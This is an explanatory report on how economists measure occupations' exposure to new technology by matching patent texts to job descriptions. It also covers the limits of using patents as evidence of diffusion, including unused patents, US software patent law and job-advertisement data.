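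Webb's method reduces a doctor's task of diagnosing a patient's condition to the verb-noun pair "diagnose condition", and a patent on a way of diagnosing a disease to "diagnose disease". The nouns differ, so a simple comparison would miss the match. Webb therefore used WordNet, a database that arranges English words from specific to general. Both "condition" and "disease" come under "state", so both pairs become "diagnose state" and the patent matches the task.

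The next step is to work out how often each pair occurs among the technology's patents. If *F* is the sum of these frequencies for the pairs in a task, *n* the number of pairs in the task and *w* the task's weight in the job, the occupation's exposure is

E = (w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + …) / (w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + …)

The table applies this to a doctor with only three tasks, each containing one pair. The figures are invented.

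| Task | General pair | Weight | Frequency per 10,000 pairs in AI patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose a patient's condition | diagnose state | 0.9 | 30 |
| Prescribe medication | prescribe drug | 0.8 | 2 |
| Supervise nurses | supervise worker | 0.3 | 0 |

The weighted frequencies add up to 28.6 and the weights to 2.0, so the doctor's exposure is 14.3 per 10,000. Nearly all of it comes from diagnosis. The number is meaningful only in comparison with the figures for other jobs.

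The method is easy to check, because anyone can list the pairs behind a score. But a pair keeps only a verb and its object, so it loses the word "patient" or "machine" that separates a doctor's task from a mechanic's. "Diagnose machine condition" also becomes "diagnose condition" and then "diagnose state", so a patent on detecting worn bearings in an engine raises the doctor's score. Patents on detecting tumours likewise raise a maintenance mechanic's score. If 20 of the 30 "diagnose state" patents in the example concern machines, removing them lowers the doctor's exposure from 14.3 to 5.3.

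### Turning whole texts into vectors

Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2021), in *Technology-Skill Complementarity and Labor Displacement*, used the whole text of both the patents and the task descriptions. The simplest way to compare two texts is to count the words they share, but this fails with synonyms. In Kogan and colleagues' example, a text with the words "dog" and "cat" means almost the same as one with "puppy" and "kitten", but they share no words, so their similarity by this measure is zero.

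Word vectors solve this problem. A program records which words tend to occur near one another in a huge collection of text, then gives each word a list of numbers, its vector, so that words used in similar surroundings get similar vectors. Kogan and colleagues used 1.9 million vectors, each with 300 numbers, that other researchers had built from 42 billion words of web text.

The vector of a whole text is the weighted average of the vectors of its nouns and verbs. Each word's weight is

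weight = (word's share of the text) × log(number of texts / number of texts with the word)

Economists call this TF-IDF weighting, for "term frequency–inverse document frequency". With natural logarithms, the inverse document frequency is 4.6 for a word found in 10 of 1,000 job descriptions and 0.7 for a word found in 500. Kogan and colleagues calculate this factor separately for patents and jobs, so words that appear in nearly every patent count for little in the patents' vectors.

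The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors A and B:

similarity = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

It is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

An invented example with two numbers per word shows how this distinguishes patients from machines. The first number stands for medicine and the second for machinery. "Diagnose" and "condition" are each (1, 1), "disease" is (2, 0), "patient" is (3, 0) and "machine" is (0, 3). Adding the numbers for each word gives (5, 2) for the task "diagnose patient condition". A patent on "diagnose disease, patient" gives (6, 1), and a patent on "diagnose machine condition" gives (2, 5).

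| Similarity to "diagnose patient condition" | All words weighted equally | "Patient" and "machine" count double |
|---|---|---|
| "Diagnose disease, patient" | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| "Diagnose machine condition" | 0.69 | 0.47 |

The medical patent is closer, even though the machine patent shares two of the task's three words. Giving more weight to the rarer words widens the gap. But the machine patent still scores well above zero, so researchers also have to set a minimum score for a match to count.

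For the job texts, Kogan and colleagues used the Dictionary of Occupational Titles (DOT), an older handbook from the US Department of Labor with more than 13,000 job descriptions. They grouped these into O\*NET's occupations and combined each occupation's tasks into one text. They then compared each one with the full text of US patents going back to 1836.

### Counting only breakthroughs

Most patents are minor, so Kogan and colleagues counted only breakthroughs, following a method by Kelly and colleagues. A breakthrough differs from the patents before it and resembles the patents after it. For each patent, they divided its total similarity to patents filed in the next ten years by its total similarity to patents filed in the previous five. They adjusted this ratio for changes in language over time and classified the top 10 percent of patents as breakthroughs.

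This rule is more useful for studying the past than for forecasting, because researchers cannot fully apply it to a patent until ten years of later patents exist. The index therefore cannot cover the newest inventions.

Kogan and colleagues then subtract the yearly average from the similarities, because patents have become longer and more technical. They set the lowest 80 percent of patent–occupation pairs to zero and rescale the rest so that a pair at the threshold scores 0 and the closest pair scores 1. If the threshold were 0.5 and the highest similarity 0.9, a pair at 0.7 would score 0.5. An occupation's exposure in a given year is the sum of its scores for all breakthrough patents of that year, divided by the US population.

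Many of the matches make sense. An 1883 knitting machine patent is closest to textile knitting and weaving machine operators, followed by people who sew by machine and by hand. The closest patent for railway conductors is an automatic train control system, and one of the closest for cashiers is a vending machine that issues credit vouchers. Over the period since 1850, the most exposed occupation is inspectors, testers, sorters, samplers and weighers, while the least exposed are mental health counsellors, dancers, funeral attendants, judges and clergy.

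In other matches, the patent and the occupation have similar descriptions but involve different work. The occupation closest to a 1922 patent on a metal wheel for vehicles is car mechanics. Mechanics handle wheels, but a better wheel does none of their repairs. It might reduce repairs if it breaks less often, or have no effect on them.

### Matching one task at a time

Meindl and colleagues kept the word vectors but compared patents with single tasks, because a text that combines all of an occupation's tasks can hide most of what a worker does. A barber's full description contains many words such as "hair", "shampoo" and "lotion", so the closest patents are likely to be for hair-care products. Bookkeeping is a small part of the text and would hardly affect the match. A robot engineer's full description will match patents on better robots, but the useful patents are those that help to plan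 a robot's path or debug its program.

Their procedure has seven steps:

1. Take every invention since 1970 that has an English abstract in PATSTAT, the EPO's patent database, and keep one patent per family. This gives 15,317,445 patents.
2. Delete references to tools from the O\*NET task statements. "Monitor geothermal operations, using programmable logic controllers" loses its last four words, so it can match patents that use any other technology.
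3. Add context to each statement from similar tasks. This gives 23,091 entries, each pairing a task with one of O\*NET's detailed work activities.
4. Calculate the similarity of every entry to every patent abstract, with TF-IDF weights and word vectors.
5. Repeat step 4 with a second set of word vectors.
6. Keep the pairs that exceed a cut-off in either set, and mark which of the patents belong to the 4IR fields.
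7. Count the 4IR patents for each task, take logarithms, and average them over each job's tasks with O\*NET's importance weights.

Task statements are short, so one word can dominate, and Step 3 addresses this. For example, "Develop engineering specifications or cost estimates for automotive design concepts" is about estimating costs in the context of car design. On its own, it might be matched to a patent on "cost-efficient automotive design", which has nothing to do with making estimates. Meindl and colleagues therefore add the other tasks in the activity "estimate operational costs", such as "analyze, estimate, or report production costs". All of these share the words about estimating costs but differ in context, so the activity gains weight. The method then repeats the original statement several times so that it still counts more than the added tasks.

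Joining the task statements within an activity helps avoid matches in the wrong context, but it can also blur distinctions between tasks. If an activity covered both diagnosing patients and diagnosing machines, joining its statements would make the two harder to tell apart again. The method therefore depends on O\*NET having grouped tasks sensibly.

The two sets of vectors in steps 4 and 5 have opposite weaknesses. The first comes from 600 billion words of general web text and represents the plain language of task statements better than the technical language of patents. The second comes from five million patents, so it helps find inventions described in unusual terms but leads to more mistakes with the wording of the tasks. Meindl and colleagues found that either set distributes patents across types of task in much the same way, and that using both covers more patents.

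### Nine standard deviations

Most patents are unrelated to most tasks, and the average similarity in the first set is 0.020. Meindl and colleagues read matches at different similarity levels and found many relevant patents above 0.197, nine standard deviations above the average. In the second set, nine standard deviations above the average is 0.170.

The scores have a long upper tail, so a cutoff of nine standard deviations keeps far more matches than it would in a bell-shaped distribution, where almost nothing lies that far out. A typical task has about 32,000 matching patents, or 0.2 percent of the total, and the number ranges from around 2,000 to more than 500,000. Of all the patents, 11,343,380 (74 percent) match at least one task, and most of those match 30 to 60 entries.

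Meindl and colleagues also tried cut-offs of ten and twelve standard deviations. Each extra standard deviation reduced the number of matched patents by around 10 percent, but the pattern of exposure across occupations stayed similar. The ranking of occupations is therefore more reliable than the number of patents matched to any one occupation.

They read the most similar patents and judged the matches good. For the task of visually inspecting finished products, the five closest patents include an automatic quality inspection system, which is clearly relevant, and a consistency test for optical fibre sensors, which is less relevant. For the task of assembling and using equipment such as catheters and oxygen suppliers, the second closest patent covers electrocardiography on freely moving animals.

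These examples are the best few matches for each task, with similarities of about 0.37 to 0.42. The cut-off is about half that, and every patent above it counts equally, so a typical score depends mostly on thousands of weaker matches that the examples do not show.

Some matches for the tasks with the most patents also look false. One of the top three activities is threading wire or cable through ducts. Many devices contain wires, cables and ducts, so many of these patents probably mention them without helping anyone thread a cable. Managing budgets for personal services and preparing budgets for green energy projects are among the activities with the fewest patents. Budgeting software is common, but inventors may describe it in general terms that don't resemble any particular kind of budget.

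In step 6, Meindl and colleagues count a patent as 4IR if any of its class codes falls within the EPO's ranges. They skip the text search that the EPO also uses to exclude patents on items such as ordinary tow bars. Their 4IR group is therefore much larger, making up 29 percent of all matched patents and 38 percent of those from 2016, whereas the EPO put the 4IR share of world patenting in 2018 at just over 11 percent.

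The two shares have different denominators because a quarter of patents match no task. But even if none of the unmatched patents were fourth industrial revolution (4IR) patents, the 2016 share would still be about 28 percent of all patents. The score probably counts some exposure to ordinary technology as exposure to 4IR technology.

### From patent counts to an occupation's score

Because patent counts vary so much between tasks, an average of the raw counts would mostly reflect a job's one or two most patented tasks. Averaging the logarithms of the counts prevents this. Suppose, with invented figures, that sterilising scissors and shampooing each match 50 4IR patents and that recommending lotions matches 5,000, because of online shopping. With the importance weights used earlier (0.8 for sterilising, 0.6 for shampooing and 0.4 for lotions), the average of the raw counts is 1,150 patents.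 The logarithms are 3.91, 3.91 and 8.52, and their weighted average is 4.94, which corresponds to about 139 patents. This score describes the barber's whole job better, but readers can't tell from it that one task has a hundred times as many patents as each of the others.

Judging by their size, the published scores appear to be natural logarithms of the number of 4IR patents in a single year. If so, the meat cutters' 2.58 stands for roughly 13 patents a year per task, and the highest score, 6.13, for about 460. The gap of 3.55 points then means about 35 times as many patents, not that the machines are 35 times better or that 35 times as many firms use them.

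The three measures also respond differently when patenting grows. Suppose inventors file twice as many patents as before, of exactly the same kinds:

| Measure | What it adds up | Change in an occupation's score |
|---|---|---|
| Webb | Frequencies of verb–noun pairs within one technology's patents | None |
| Kogan and colleagues | Similarities to one year's breakthrough patents | Doubles |
| Meindl and colleagues | Logarithms of patent counts | Rises by 0.69 |

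Webb's score measures how a technology's patents are distributed across tasks, not how many there are, so it stays the same if patents grow in the same proportion across all tasks. It therefore shows where inventors are directing a technology but cannot show how far the technology has progressed, although Meindl and colleagues list Webb's AI score next to their own under "current diffusion".

The age of the job description affects all of these scores. Webb matched patents to O\*NET's 2017 task list. Meindl and colleagues used the 2020 list for their general scores, and they warn that today's task lists may describe the same jobs poorly for earlier decades. Recent descriptions also contain tasks that technology has created. Once offices had computers, job descriptions mentioned them, and so now resemble computer patents. A high score can therefore reflect a change in the job that has already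 happened. When Meindl and colleagues compared their scores with later job growth, they switched to the task descriptions of 2012, the year the comparison starts.

### Matching sentences

An average of word vectors ignores word order, so "a robot inspects the worker's welds" and "a worker inspects the robot's welds" have identical vectors. Newer language models avoid this by producing a sentence vector that depends on how the words relate to one another. *The Impact of AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* (2023) uses this kind of deep learning to match AI patents to job tasks. Unlike older studies of computers, it finds that the patents affect non-routine tasks as well as routine ones.

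Prytkova, Ciarli and colleagues also used sentence vectors in *The Employment Impact of Emerging Digital Technologies* (2024). They grouped recent patents into 40 digital technologies and compared these with the official descriptions of occupations in the international classification and of industries in the European one. This gave each technology one set of scores for occupations and another for industries, which researchers can apply to European employment data without first converting American job titles. But an official description of an occupation is more general than a list of its tasks, so it gives the model less detail to match.

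Sentence vectors should reduce mistakes like confusing a machine with a patient. But they do not distinguish inventions that do a worker's task from inventions that give the worker a better tool, and patents for either kind can be close to the job.

### Why similarity cannot separate replacing from helping

A patent discussed by Kogan and colleagues illustrates this problem. The patent most similar to the job of loan interviewers and clerks is for an "Automatic business and financial transaction processing system". The job description includes calling or writing to credit bureaus, employers and personal references to check an applicant's credit. The inventors described loan processing as labour-intensive and designed a system that does the clerk's work, so that loan applications could be screened cheaply.

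One of the patents most similar to the job description of database administrators is for a database system that updates and retrieves data at high speed. Administrators coordinate changes to databases, so the patent and the job description share a subject. But the system does not coordinate those changes, and it probably makes administrators more productive.

Both patents have high cosine similarity to their jobs, so the score does not distinguish them. Economists call the first kind automation, or labour-saving technology, and the second augmentation. A similarity score measures whether an invention and a job concern the same things, but not whether the invention takes over the work. That depends on what the invention does to those things, which can differ even when the texts use almost the same words.

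Kogan and colleagues at first used the data to test whether patents similar to a worker's tasks substituted for the worker, rather than assuming that they did. They also built a second score from the patent wording that best predicted falling employment. This score had a correlation of about 75 percent with their similarity measure, and they concluded that the similarity measure mainly identifies labour-displacing inventions. But the second score defines labour-saving language by what happened to employment, which other changes could also have caused. In the August 2022 revision of the paper, *Technology, Vintage-Specific Human Capital, and Labor Displacement*, they wrote that the similarity measure appeared to capture both labour-saving inventions and technologies requiring skills that existing workers may lack.

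### Splitting the job into routine and non-routine tasks

One solution is to separate the routine and non-routine tasks in a job description before matching. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023), in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, asked GPT-4 whether each task in the DOT was routine, and it labelled about 62 percent of them routine. Each occupation's share of routine tasks has an 81 percent correlation with an older, widely used measure of routine work.

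They then calculated two similarities between each breakthrough patent and each occupation, one for the routine tasks and one for the rest. They treat a patent close to the routine tasks as labour-saving, because a machine can follow repeatable instructions. A patent close to the non-routine tasks counts as labour-augmenting, since they expect a person to keep doing those tasks with better tools. For each type of task,

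exposure = share of the job's tasks × ln(1 + sum of similarities)

Suppose 60 percent of a job's tasks are routine, and the similarity scores between the year's breakthrough patents and the job's tasks sum to 9 for the routine tasks and 4 for the others. The job's labour-saving exposure is 0.6 × ln(1 + 9), or 1.38, and its labour-augmenting exposure is 0.4 × ln(1 + 4), or 0.64.

With this method, one patent can be labour-saving for one job and augmenting for another. A 1987 patent covers a process for copying DNA. The non-routine tasks closest to it are those of biochemists, so it counts as augmenting for them. The routine tasks closest to it are those of laboratory technicians, so it counts as labour-saving for them. A patent can also be both for the same job. One automated loan processing system is close to both the routine and the non-routine tasks of loan officers, and Kogan and colleagues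 say it is not obvious which effect is larger.

The method's weak point is its assumption that machines replace people in routine tasks and help them in the others. Kogan and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and test it against later wages and employment. It is reasonable for the period they study, 1980 to 2016, but much less safe for recent AI, which can write, design and program. If an AI system drafted a building plan without an architect, the method would class the system's patent as augmentation because it would be close to the architect's non-routine tasks.

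Their scores also vary by industry, because they assign each patent to the industry of the company that owns it. This lets them compare people who do the same job in different industries. However, this method credits inventions to the industry that makes them, a problem Mann and Püttmann avoided by using the Canadian records.

### Comparing patents with what a job produces

*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) separates the two effects in another way. It compares patents with two descriptions of each occupation, one of what the workers do and one of what they produce. Technology may replace work that its patent resembles, but when the patent instead resembles the product or service, the technology may improve that output, widen its uses and raise demand for the people who supply it.

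To describe the work, Autor and colleagues used the DOT's task descriptions, removing job titles so that the text describes only activities. For the output, they used the Census Bureau's Alphabetical Index of Occupations and Industries, which the Bureau's staff use to sort the job titles that people write on census forms. Each edition contains tens of thousands of titles, such as "Technician, fingernail" and "Solar photovoltaic electrician", grouped under broader occupations. Such titles indicate what the specialist provides but give little information about the steps of the work.

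Apart from the texts, the procedure is the same for both:

1. Remove common words and keep the nouns and verbs of every patent, task description and group of titles.
2. Turn each text into a TF-IDF-weighted average of word vectors.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity of each patent to each occupation's tasks and to its titles.
4. Keep the 15 percent of pairs that are most similar.
5. Count the remaining patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cite more often than others of the same age.

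A patent that matches an occupation's tasks counts as automation, and one that matches its titles counts as augmentation. A patent can be both or neither. Both scores use the same matching procedure, so any difference between them must come from the difference between the task and title texts.

| Patent | Matched text | Occupation | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic mail processing apparatus (1976) | Tasks | Mail and paper handlers | Automation |
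| Wash-and-wear coat (1979) | Tasks | Laundry and dry-cleaning workers | Automation |
| Method of strengthening and repairing fingernails (1999) | Titles | Miscellaneous personal appearance workers | Augmentation |
| System for highly efficient solar power conversion | Titles | Electrical and electronics engineers | Augmentation |

The coat shows how broad this idea of automation is. Mann and Püttmann would not count it because it carries out no process, but people who own a coat that needs no pressing give laundries less work. The fingernail patent, by contrast, gives nail technicians a new service to sell, although it may also change how they do the old ones.

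Autor and colleagues tested the distinction between augmentation and automation patents by looking at which occupations gained new job titles. Census staff add a title when coders keep finding an entry that fits no existing one and managers agree that it is distinct and common enough. "Mental-health counselor" entered the index in 1970 and "Artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000. Occupations with more augmentation patents gained more new titles, while automation patents did not predict them. The test is demanding because occupations with many patents of one kind usually have many of the other.

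The same index supplies both the text used to match augmentation patents to occupations and the new titles that those patents are supposed to predict. An occupation might therefore be matched to more patents and gain more new titles just because its existing titles contain many technical terms. Autor and colleagues also used breakthrough inventions from two decades earlier to predict later patents. This makes it less likely that the new jobs prompted the patents, but the texts still overlap.

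The two methods can classify the same invention differently. Kogan and colleagues count a patent on estimating construction costs as augmenting for architects, because it is closest to their non-routine tasks. If estimating costs is in the architects' task description, the method of Autor and colleagues would probably count the patent as automation, and would count it as augmentation only if it also resembled a job title. Neither classification is clearly wrong, because the software may do the estimating and still help architects win more work.

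Unlike both of these methods, Montobbio, Staccioli, Virgillito and Vivarelli looked at what inventors say their robots are for in *Robots and the origin of their labour-saving impact* (2022). They searched the full text of US robot patents for wording about saving labour, such as reducing the number of workers or the cost of their time, and read the results to remove false matches. In a later paper, *Labour-saving automation* (2024), they compared O\*NET tasks with the official definitions of these patents' class codes to find the occupations most exposed to the patents.

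Of the three approaches, this one provides the most direct evidence of an intention to replace workers. The loan-screening patent would be an obvious candidate if the method covered software, since its inventors complained about the cost of labour. But inventors need not mention labour, and an invention whose patent describes only a gripper's mechanics may save as much labour as one whose patent mentions the saving. Matching through class codes also loses detail, because every patent with the same code gets the same description.

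## What a patent says, and does not say, about diffusion

Even a perfect match between a patent and a task would show only that somebody had invented something for that task. Meindl and colleagues read more into the match by classing their score as a measure of "current diffusion", which implies that the inventions have already spread through workplaces.

### The case for patents

The rules of the patent system partly support Meindl and colleagues' argument that patents document existing technology. An invention must be new and useful, and the cost of lawyers, filing and renewal discourages owners from patenting ideas with no prospects. Every patent has a filing date, so researchers can follow a technology over decades. *The Diffusion of New Technologies* (Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues, 2024) points out that US law also requires a patent to describe the invention and at least some of the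 main ways to apply it.

*The Impact of AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* presents patents as a more objective source than business surveys. Managers who answer surveys may exaggerate the positives or interpret the same question in different ways, and statisticians update the surveys infrequently.

Mann and Püttmann found that industries with more automation patents tended to have more computer capital and more robot shipments. This is evidence of a link between patents and diffusion, because robot shipments count machines that customers bought. But they compared whole industries, and a car maker can have many robots and many relevant patents without using the inventions in those patents. They also say they had to make assumptions about how useful patents are and how firms implement them.

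US law lets inventors patent a device without building it, provided their description would let a skilled person make one. Some patents therefore cover machines that have never been built.

### Patents that nobody uses

*Used, blocking and sleeping patents* (Torrisi, Gambardella and colleagues, 2016) reports a survey of inventors in Europe, Israel, Japan and the United States about European patent applications for inventions first filed between 2003 and 2005. The inventors answered between 2009 and 2011, roughly four to eight years after the first filings. Companies had used 60.6 percent of their patents in some way. They had put 57.6 percent into their own products or processes, licensed 6.4 percent, sold 4.3 percent and used 4 percent to found new firms, with some overlap.

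Torrisi and colleagues classed unused patents as strategic if the inventor rated blocking competitors as an important reason for filing, and called the rest "sleeping" patents.

| Patents | Used | Unused, blocking was important | Unused, other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 61% | 26% | 13% |
| Inventors in Japan | 54% | 36% | 10% |
| Inventors in the United States | 64% | 24% | 13% |
| Large firms | 56% | 30% | 14% |
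| Consumer goods and construction | 76% | 16% | 8% |

In chemicals and pharmaceuticals, nearly half of the patents were unused.

Walsh, Lee and Jung (2016), in *Win, lose or draw?*, surveyed US inventors and reached a similar total. Owners had commercialised 55 percent of "triadic" patents, which protect an invention in Europe, Japan and the United States. But the survey explains the rest differently, since only 17 percent of the patents were both uncommercialised and at least partly meant to pre-empt rivals. Plain failure was a more common reason for not commercialising a patent.

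The figures of Torrisi and colleagues are compatible with that explanation. Inventors rated blocking as important for 67 percent of all patents, and the blocking group makes up the same share of unused patents (26.3 out of 39.4). If companies left patents unused mainly to block rivals, the motive should be more common among unused patents than among the rest.

Both surveys probably overstate how often owners use patents in general, because companies tend to seek foreign protection for their better inventions. Even so, they contradict the claim that owners commercialise 10 percent of patents or fewer, which Walsh (2023) calls a "folk statistic" in *What Share of Patents Is Commercialized?*

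That low figure does fit Chinese universities, which had put 10.1 percent of their invention patents into production by the end of 2025, according to China Daily. Research institutes had put 17.2 percent into production. For companies, *China has Amassed 5 Million Invention Patents, Emphasizing Quality over Quantity* (2025), from China's patent office, CNIPA, gives 53.3 percent in 2024, up from 44.9 percent in 2020. Mann and Püttmann relied partly on university patents because these are unlikely to respond to the US labour market. If universities elsewhere are similar, this is a problem, because those patents may also be the least likely to reach a workplace.

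Unused patents matter less for the ranking of occupations than for the claim about diffusion. Meindl and colleagues' score appears to be a natural logarithm, so if owners used 76 percent of the patents near one job and 52 percent of those near another, removing the unused ones would change the gap between the two jobs' scores by about 0.4, while the scores span 3.55 points.

A used patent may also have only one user. In these surveys, a patent counts as used if its owner applies it in a single process in its own factory, even if no other firm uses it.

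Matching patents with product announcements is one way to get closer to products on sale. In *Patents That Work for a Living*, a post for the European Corporate Governance Institute, the finance researchers Harford, He and Qiu describe doing this for US listed companies between 2002 and 2022. They used word vectors to compare patent texts with descriptions of new products, and counted the most similar 20 percent of pairs as matches. Companies whose recent patents matched more of their launches went on to have higher sales growth and profits, almost entirely because of their high-value patents.

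Because the researchers fixed the share of matching pairs at 20 percent, their method can compare companies but can't show what share of all patents reach the market. It also follows a product only to its launch, before anyone has bought it.

### Technology that spreads without patents

Some inventions never appear in a patent count. A company can keep its methods secret from rivals instead of patenting them. Torrisi and colleagues cite several surveys in which research managers rated patents as a fairly weak way to protect an innovation. Developers who release software or AI models for anyone to use have little reason to pay for a right to exclude others. There is no good estimate of how much technology patent counts miss for these two reasons, because secret inventions leave no comparable record.

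The number of patents behind each product also varies by industry. A drug may depend on a few patents, while a phone combines components that many companies have patented. Torrisi and colleagues cite a measure of how much different firms' patents overlap, which averages 3.6 in pharmaceuticals and cosmetics, 62 in semiconductors and 103 in telecommunications. Where overlap is high, companies file additional patents to strengthen their position in negotiations with other patent owners.

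This especially affects 4IR scores, because connectivity is a core 4IR technology. A job whose tasks resemble telecommunications patents may score highly partly because phone companies file so many of them.

Filing habits can also change. Between 2005 and 2012, annual applications rose by 30 percent at the European Patent Office and by 39 percent at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO). If companies had filed 39 percent more patents near every task only to strengthen their bargaining position, each occupation's score would have risen by 0.33 with no new technology in any workplace.

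### Software patents after Alice

US courts have made it harder to patent software for office tasks. The Patent Act allows patents on "any new and useful process, machine, manufacture, or composition of matter", but the Supreme Court excludes laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas. In *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank International* (2014), the Court considered a computerised scheme in which an intermediary made sure both sides of a financial deal could pay. It ruled unanimously that running an abstract idea on an ordinary computer does not make the idea patentable.

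The USPTO studied 33 fields of technology that the *Alice* decision affected. In the 18 months after the decision, examiners' first responses in those fields became 31 percent more likely to reject an invention as ineligible, according to IPWatchdog's *A Look at the Data* (2020). The USPTO gave its examiners new guidance in January 2019 and reported that such rejections were 25 percent less likely a year later. If nothing else changed in between, the two shifts almost cancel out (1.31 × 0.75 = 0.98). The USPTO's *Adjusting to Alice* (2020) also concludes that the guidance largely reversed the effect.

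The courts have not followed the patent office. In April 2025 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for US patent cases, decided *Recentive Analytics v. Fox*. The Fed Circuit Blog's *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp* explains that the patents covered machine learning that draws up and updates event schedules and television network maps. Holland & Knight's *Top Section 101 Patent Eligibility Stories of 2025* (2025), a law firm's review, quotes the court's ruling that inventors cannot patent claims that merely "apply established methods of machine learning to a new data environment".

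The Supreme Court declined to hear Recentive's appeal in December 2025. In September 2026 the Federal Circuit rejected patent claims on calculating profitability (Esfandiari, 2026, *CAFC Finds Profitability-Calculation Patent Claims Ineligible*). Two months later the Supreme Court declined to hear two more appeals over computer-related inventions (Brachmann, 2026, *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit’s Section 101 Analysis*).

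Improvements to the models themselves are more likely to be patentable. Bloomberg Government's *AI Patent Eligibility Has Shifted With One Machine-Learning Case* explains that the USPTO decision *Desjardins*, which the office added to its guidance in December 2025, treats specific technical improvements to AI systems as patentable.

Together, these rules favour patents that describe how AI works over patents that apply it to a particular job. This is a problem for text matching, which depends on the patent naming the job's activities. A patent on a faster way to train a model will resemble a description of a computer scientist's work, even if most of the model's users are clerks.

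*Alice* probably has a limited effect on the existing scores. It applies only in the United States, and companies still file applications that a court might later reject. Among the patents that Meindl and colleagues matched to tasks, the 4IR share was higher in 2016 than over the whole period, so digital patenting had not collapsed two years after the decision.

The rules on what can be patented could also loosen. In July 2026 a Senate committee took up the Patent Eligibility Restoration Act, which *The Supreme Court Broke Patent Eligibility* (Osenga, 2026) presents as a remedy for the Court's decisions. If the act passes, the number of patents on office software could rise without any change in what offices use.

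### Why chatbots may hardly show up

General-purpose language models are an extreme case of technology that patents miss. A patent on an older program for insurance underwriters might mention insurance applications and risk, and so match the underwriters' tasks. A patent on a language model describes how software processes and generates text. Underwriters can ask a chatbot to summarize an application, but nobody patents that request, and no patent links the chatbot to underwriting. Companies that build underwriting software around a purchased model may be able to patent little more if they only apply an established method to new data.

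*The Impact of AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* matches each O\*NET task to the most similar of 12,984 US AI patents from 2015 to 2020. It counts a task as affected if its similarity to that patent is above the 90th percentile, and an occupation's score is the share of its tasks that are affected. Insurance underwriters, brokerage clerks and management analysts are among the 20 occupations with the lowest scores, along with pile-driver operators and floor sanders.

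Other office jobs score highly. The method counts 50 percent of health records technicians' tasks and 40 percent of medical transcriptionists' tasks as affected. The transcriptionists' closest patent covers automatically generating clinical summaries, which is very close to their work. Patents therefore do capture office technology when someone invents a tool for the specific job.

The low scores may have been right at the time, because language models could do little for an underwriter in 2020, so they don't prove that patents miss chatbots. To test that explanation, researchers would need patents filed since chatbots became popular. Patent offices usually publish an application 18 months after filing, so a count made in December 2026 would miss most applications filed since mid-2025.

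China takes an average of 15 months to decide whether to grant a patent, down from 20 at the end of 2020. China Daily's *China Reports Rise in Patents and Stronger IP Enforcement* (2026) describes this as among the shortest review times in the world.

The delay is even longer in the data of Meindl and colleagues. Their patents run to 2020, but the number of patents falls from 2013 onwards, and steeply after 2017. Meindl and colleagues attribute this to the time it takes patents to reach the database. They consider their analysis most useful up to 2015, seven years before the release of ChatGPT.

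### Trivial and major inventions

A plain count of patents gives a new cable clip as much weight as the first barcode reader. Most patents are worth little to their owners, so a high count can consist mostly of minor inventions.

The most common remedy is to weight patents by how often later patents cite them. Kalyani and colleagues divide a patent's citations by the average for patents filed in the same field and year. If that average is 8, a patent with 24 citations counts as three patents and an uncited patent counts as zero. Dividing by the average prevents older patents from counting for more just because they have had longer to collect citations.

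Citations seem to reflect a patent's value. Gruner, in a law journal article, found that valuable patents attract further citations after they expire, whereas citations to abandoned patents hardly change once the rights lapse. But inventors, their lawyers and examiners make these citations, so a heavily cited patent has influenced other inventions but its product may still have few buyers.

The breakthrough method of Kogan and colleagues has the same limit because it also measures patents against later ones. Citations take years to build up too, so they are least reliable for the newest inventions.

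### Following inventions into job advertisements

Kalyani and colleagues (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2025) take the names of new technologies from patents and then look for those names in texts that employers and company managers produce.

1. Collect all two-word phrases that occur at least twice in one of about three million patents awarded to US inventors, with applications from 1976 to 2014. This gives 17 million phrases.
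2. Drop phrases that were already in everyday use before 1970, and keep those in patents with at least 1,000 weighted citations in total. This leaves 36,563.
3. Keep phrases that match a Wikipedia page with sections typical of a technology, such as "applications". This removes phrases like "performance metrics".
4. Find each phrase's "emergence year", the first year in which it reaches 100 citation-weighted patents and then grows by at least 10 percent a year for five years. The 1,899 phrases that pass describe 1,286 technologies.
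5. Search for the phrases in about 200 million US online job advertisements from 2010 to 2019 and in 321,373 earnings calls, in which listed companies discuss their results with investors.

About 51 million job advertisements mention at least one of the technologies. To avoid counting a company's description of itself, Kalyani and colleagues ignore the first and last 50 words of each advertisement. They read 1,000 of the matches, and in 91 percent the technology was part of the work, as in a job entering data on a touch screen.

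Patents and advertisements broadly agree on which technologies matter, since phrases with more citation-weighted patents also tend to appear in more advertisements. But they disagree enormously about scale:

| Earnings calls that mention the technology | Job advertisements per technology | Patents per technology |
|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 141,634 | 7,682 |
| 10 to 99 | 26,128 | 4,287 |
| Fewer than 10 | 1,165 | 3,005 |

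The top group averages about 122 times as many advertisements as the bottom group but only 2.6 times as many patents. Part of the difference comes from how employers word advertisements. The bottom group includes a type of transistor, for example, which workers may use inside other devices without an employer ever naming it. Still, the 276 most frequently mentioned technologies account for 77 percent of advertisements that mention a new technology, and patent counts alone would not show how far ahead they are.

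Kalyani and colleagues compare 917 urban areas to measure how fast a technology spreads. They divide each area's share of the technology's advertisements by its share of all advertisements, so an area with a proportionate share gets a 1. They then divide the standard deviation of these values by their mean. If two areas of equal size split a technology's advertisements evenly, the result is 0. If one area has them all, the values are 2 and 0 and the result is 1.

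For the most discussed technologies, the measure averages 5.58 in the year a technology emerges and falls by 0.068 a year, which implies 82 years until the jobs are evenly spread. Following each technology over time gives an estimate of 54 years. Both estimates assume the decline stays linear far beyond the data, which cover few technologies older than 30 years. The first decade is better documented, and the measure falls by only 18.5 percent in that time.

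The concentration of advertisements falls at different speeds across places, firms, occupations and industries:

| Spread across | Fall in concentration per year |
|---|---|
| Urban areas | 1.8% |
| Firms | 1.6% |
| Occupations | 0.7% |
| Industries | 0.4% (not clearly different from zero) |

The slow spread across occupations matters most for exposure scores, but it doesn't necessarily mean slow adoption. A technology for radiologists can reach every hospital and still concern only a few occupations.

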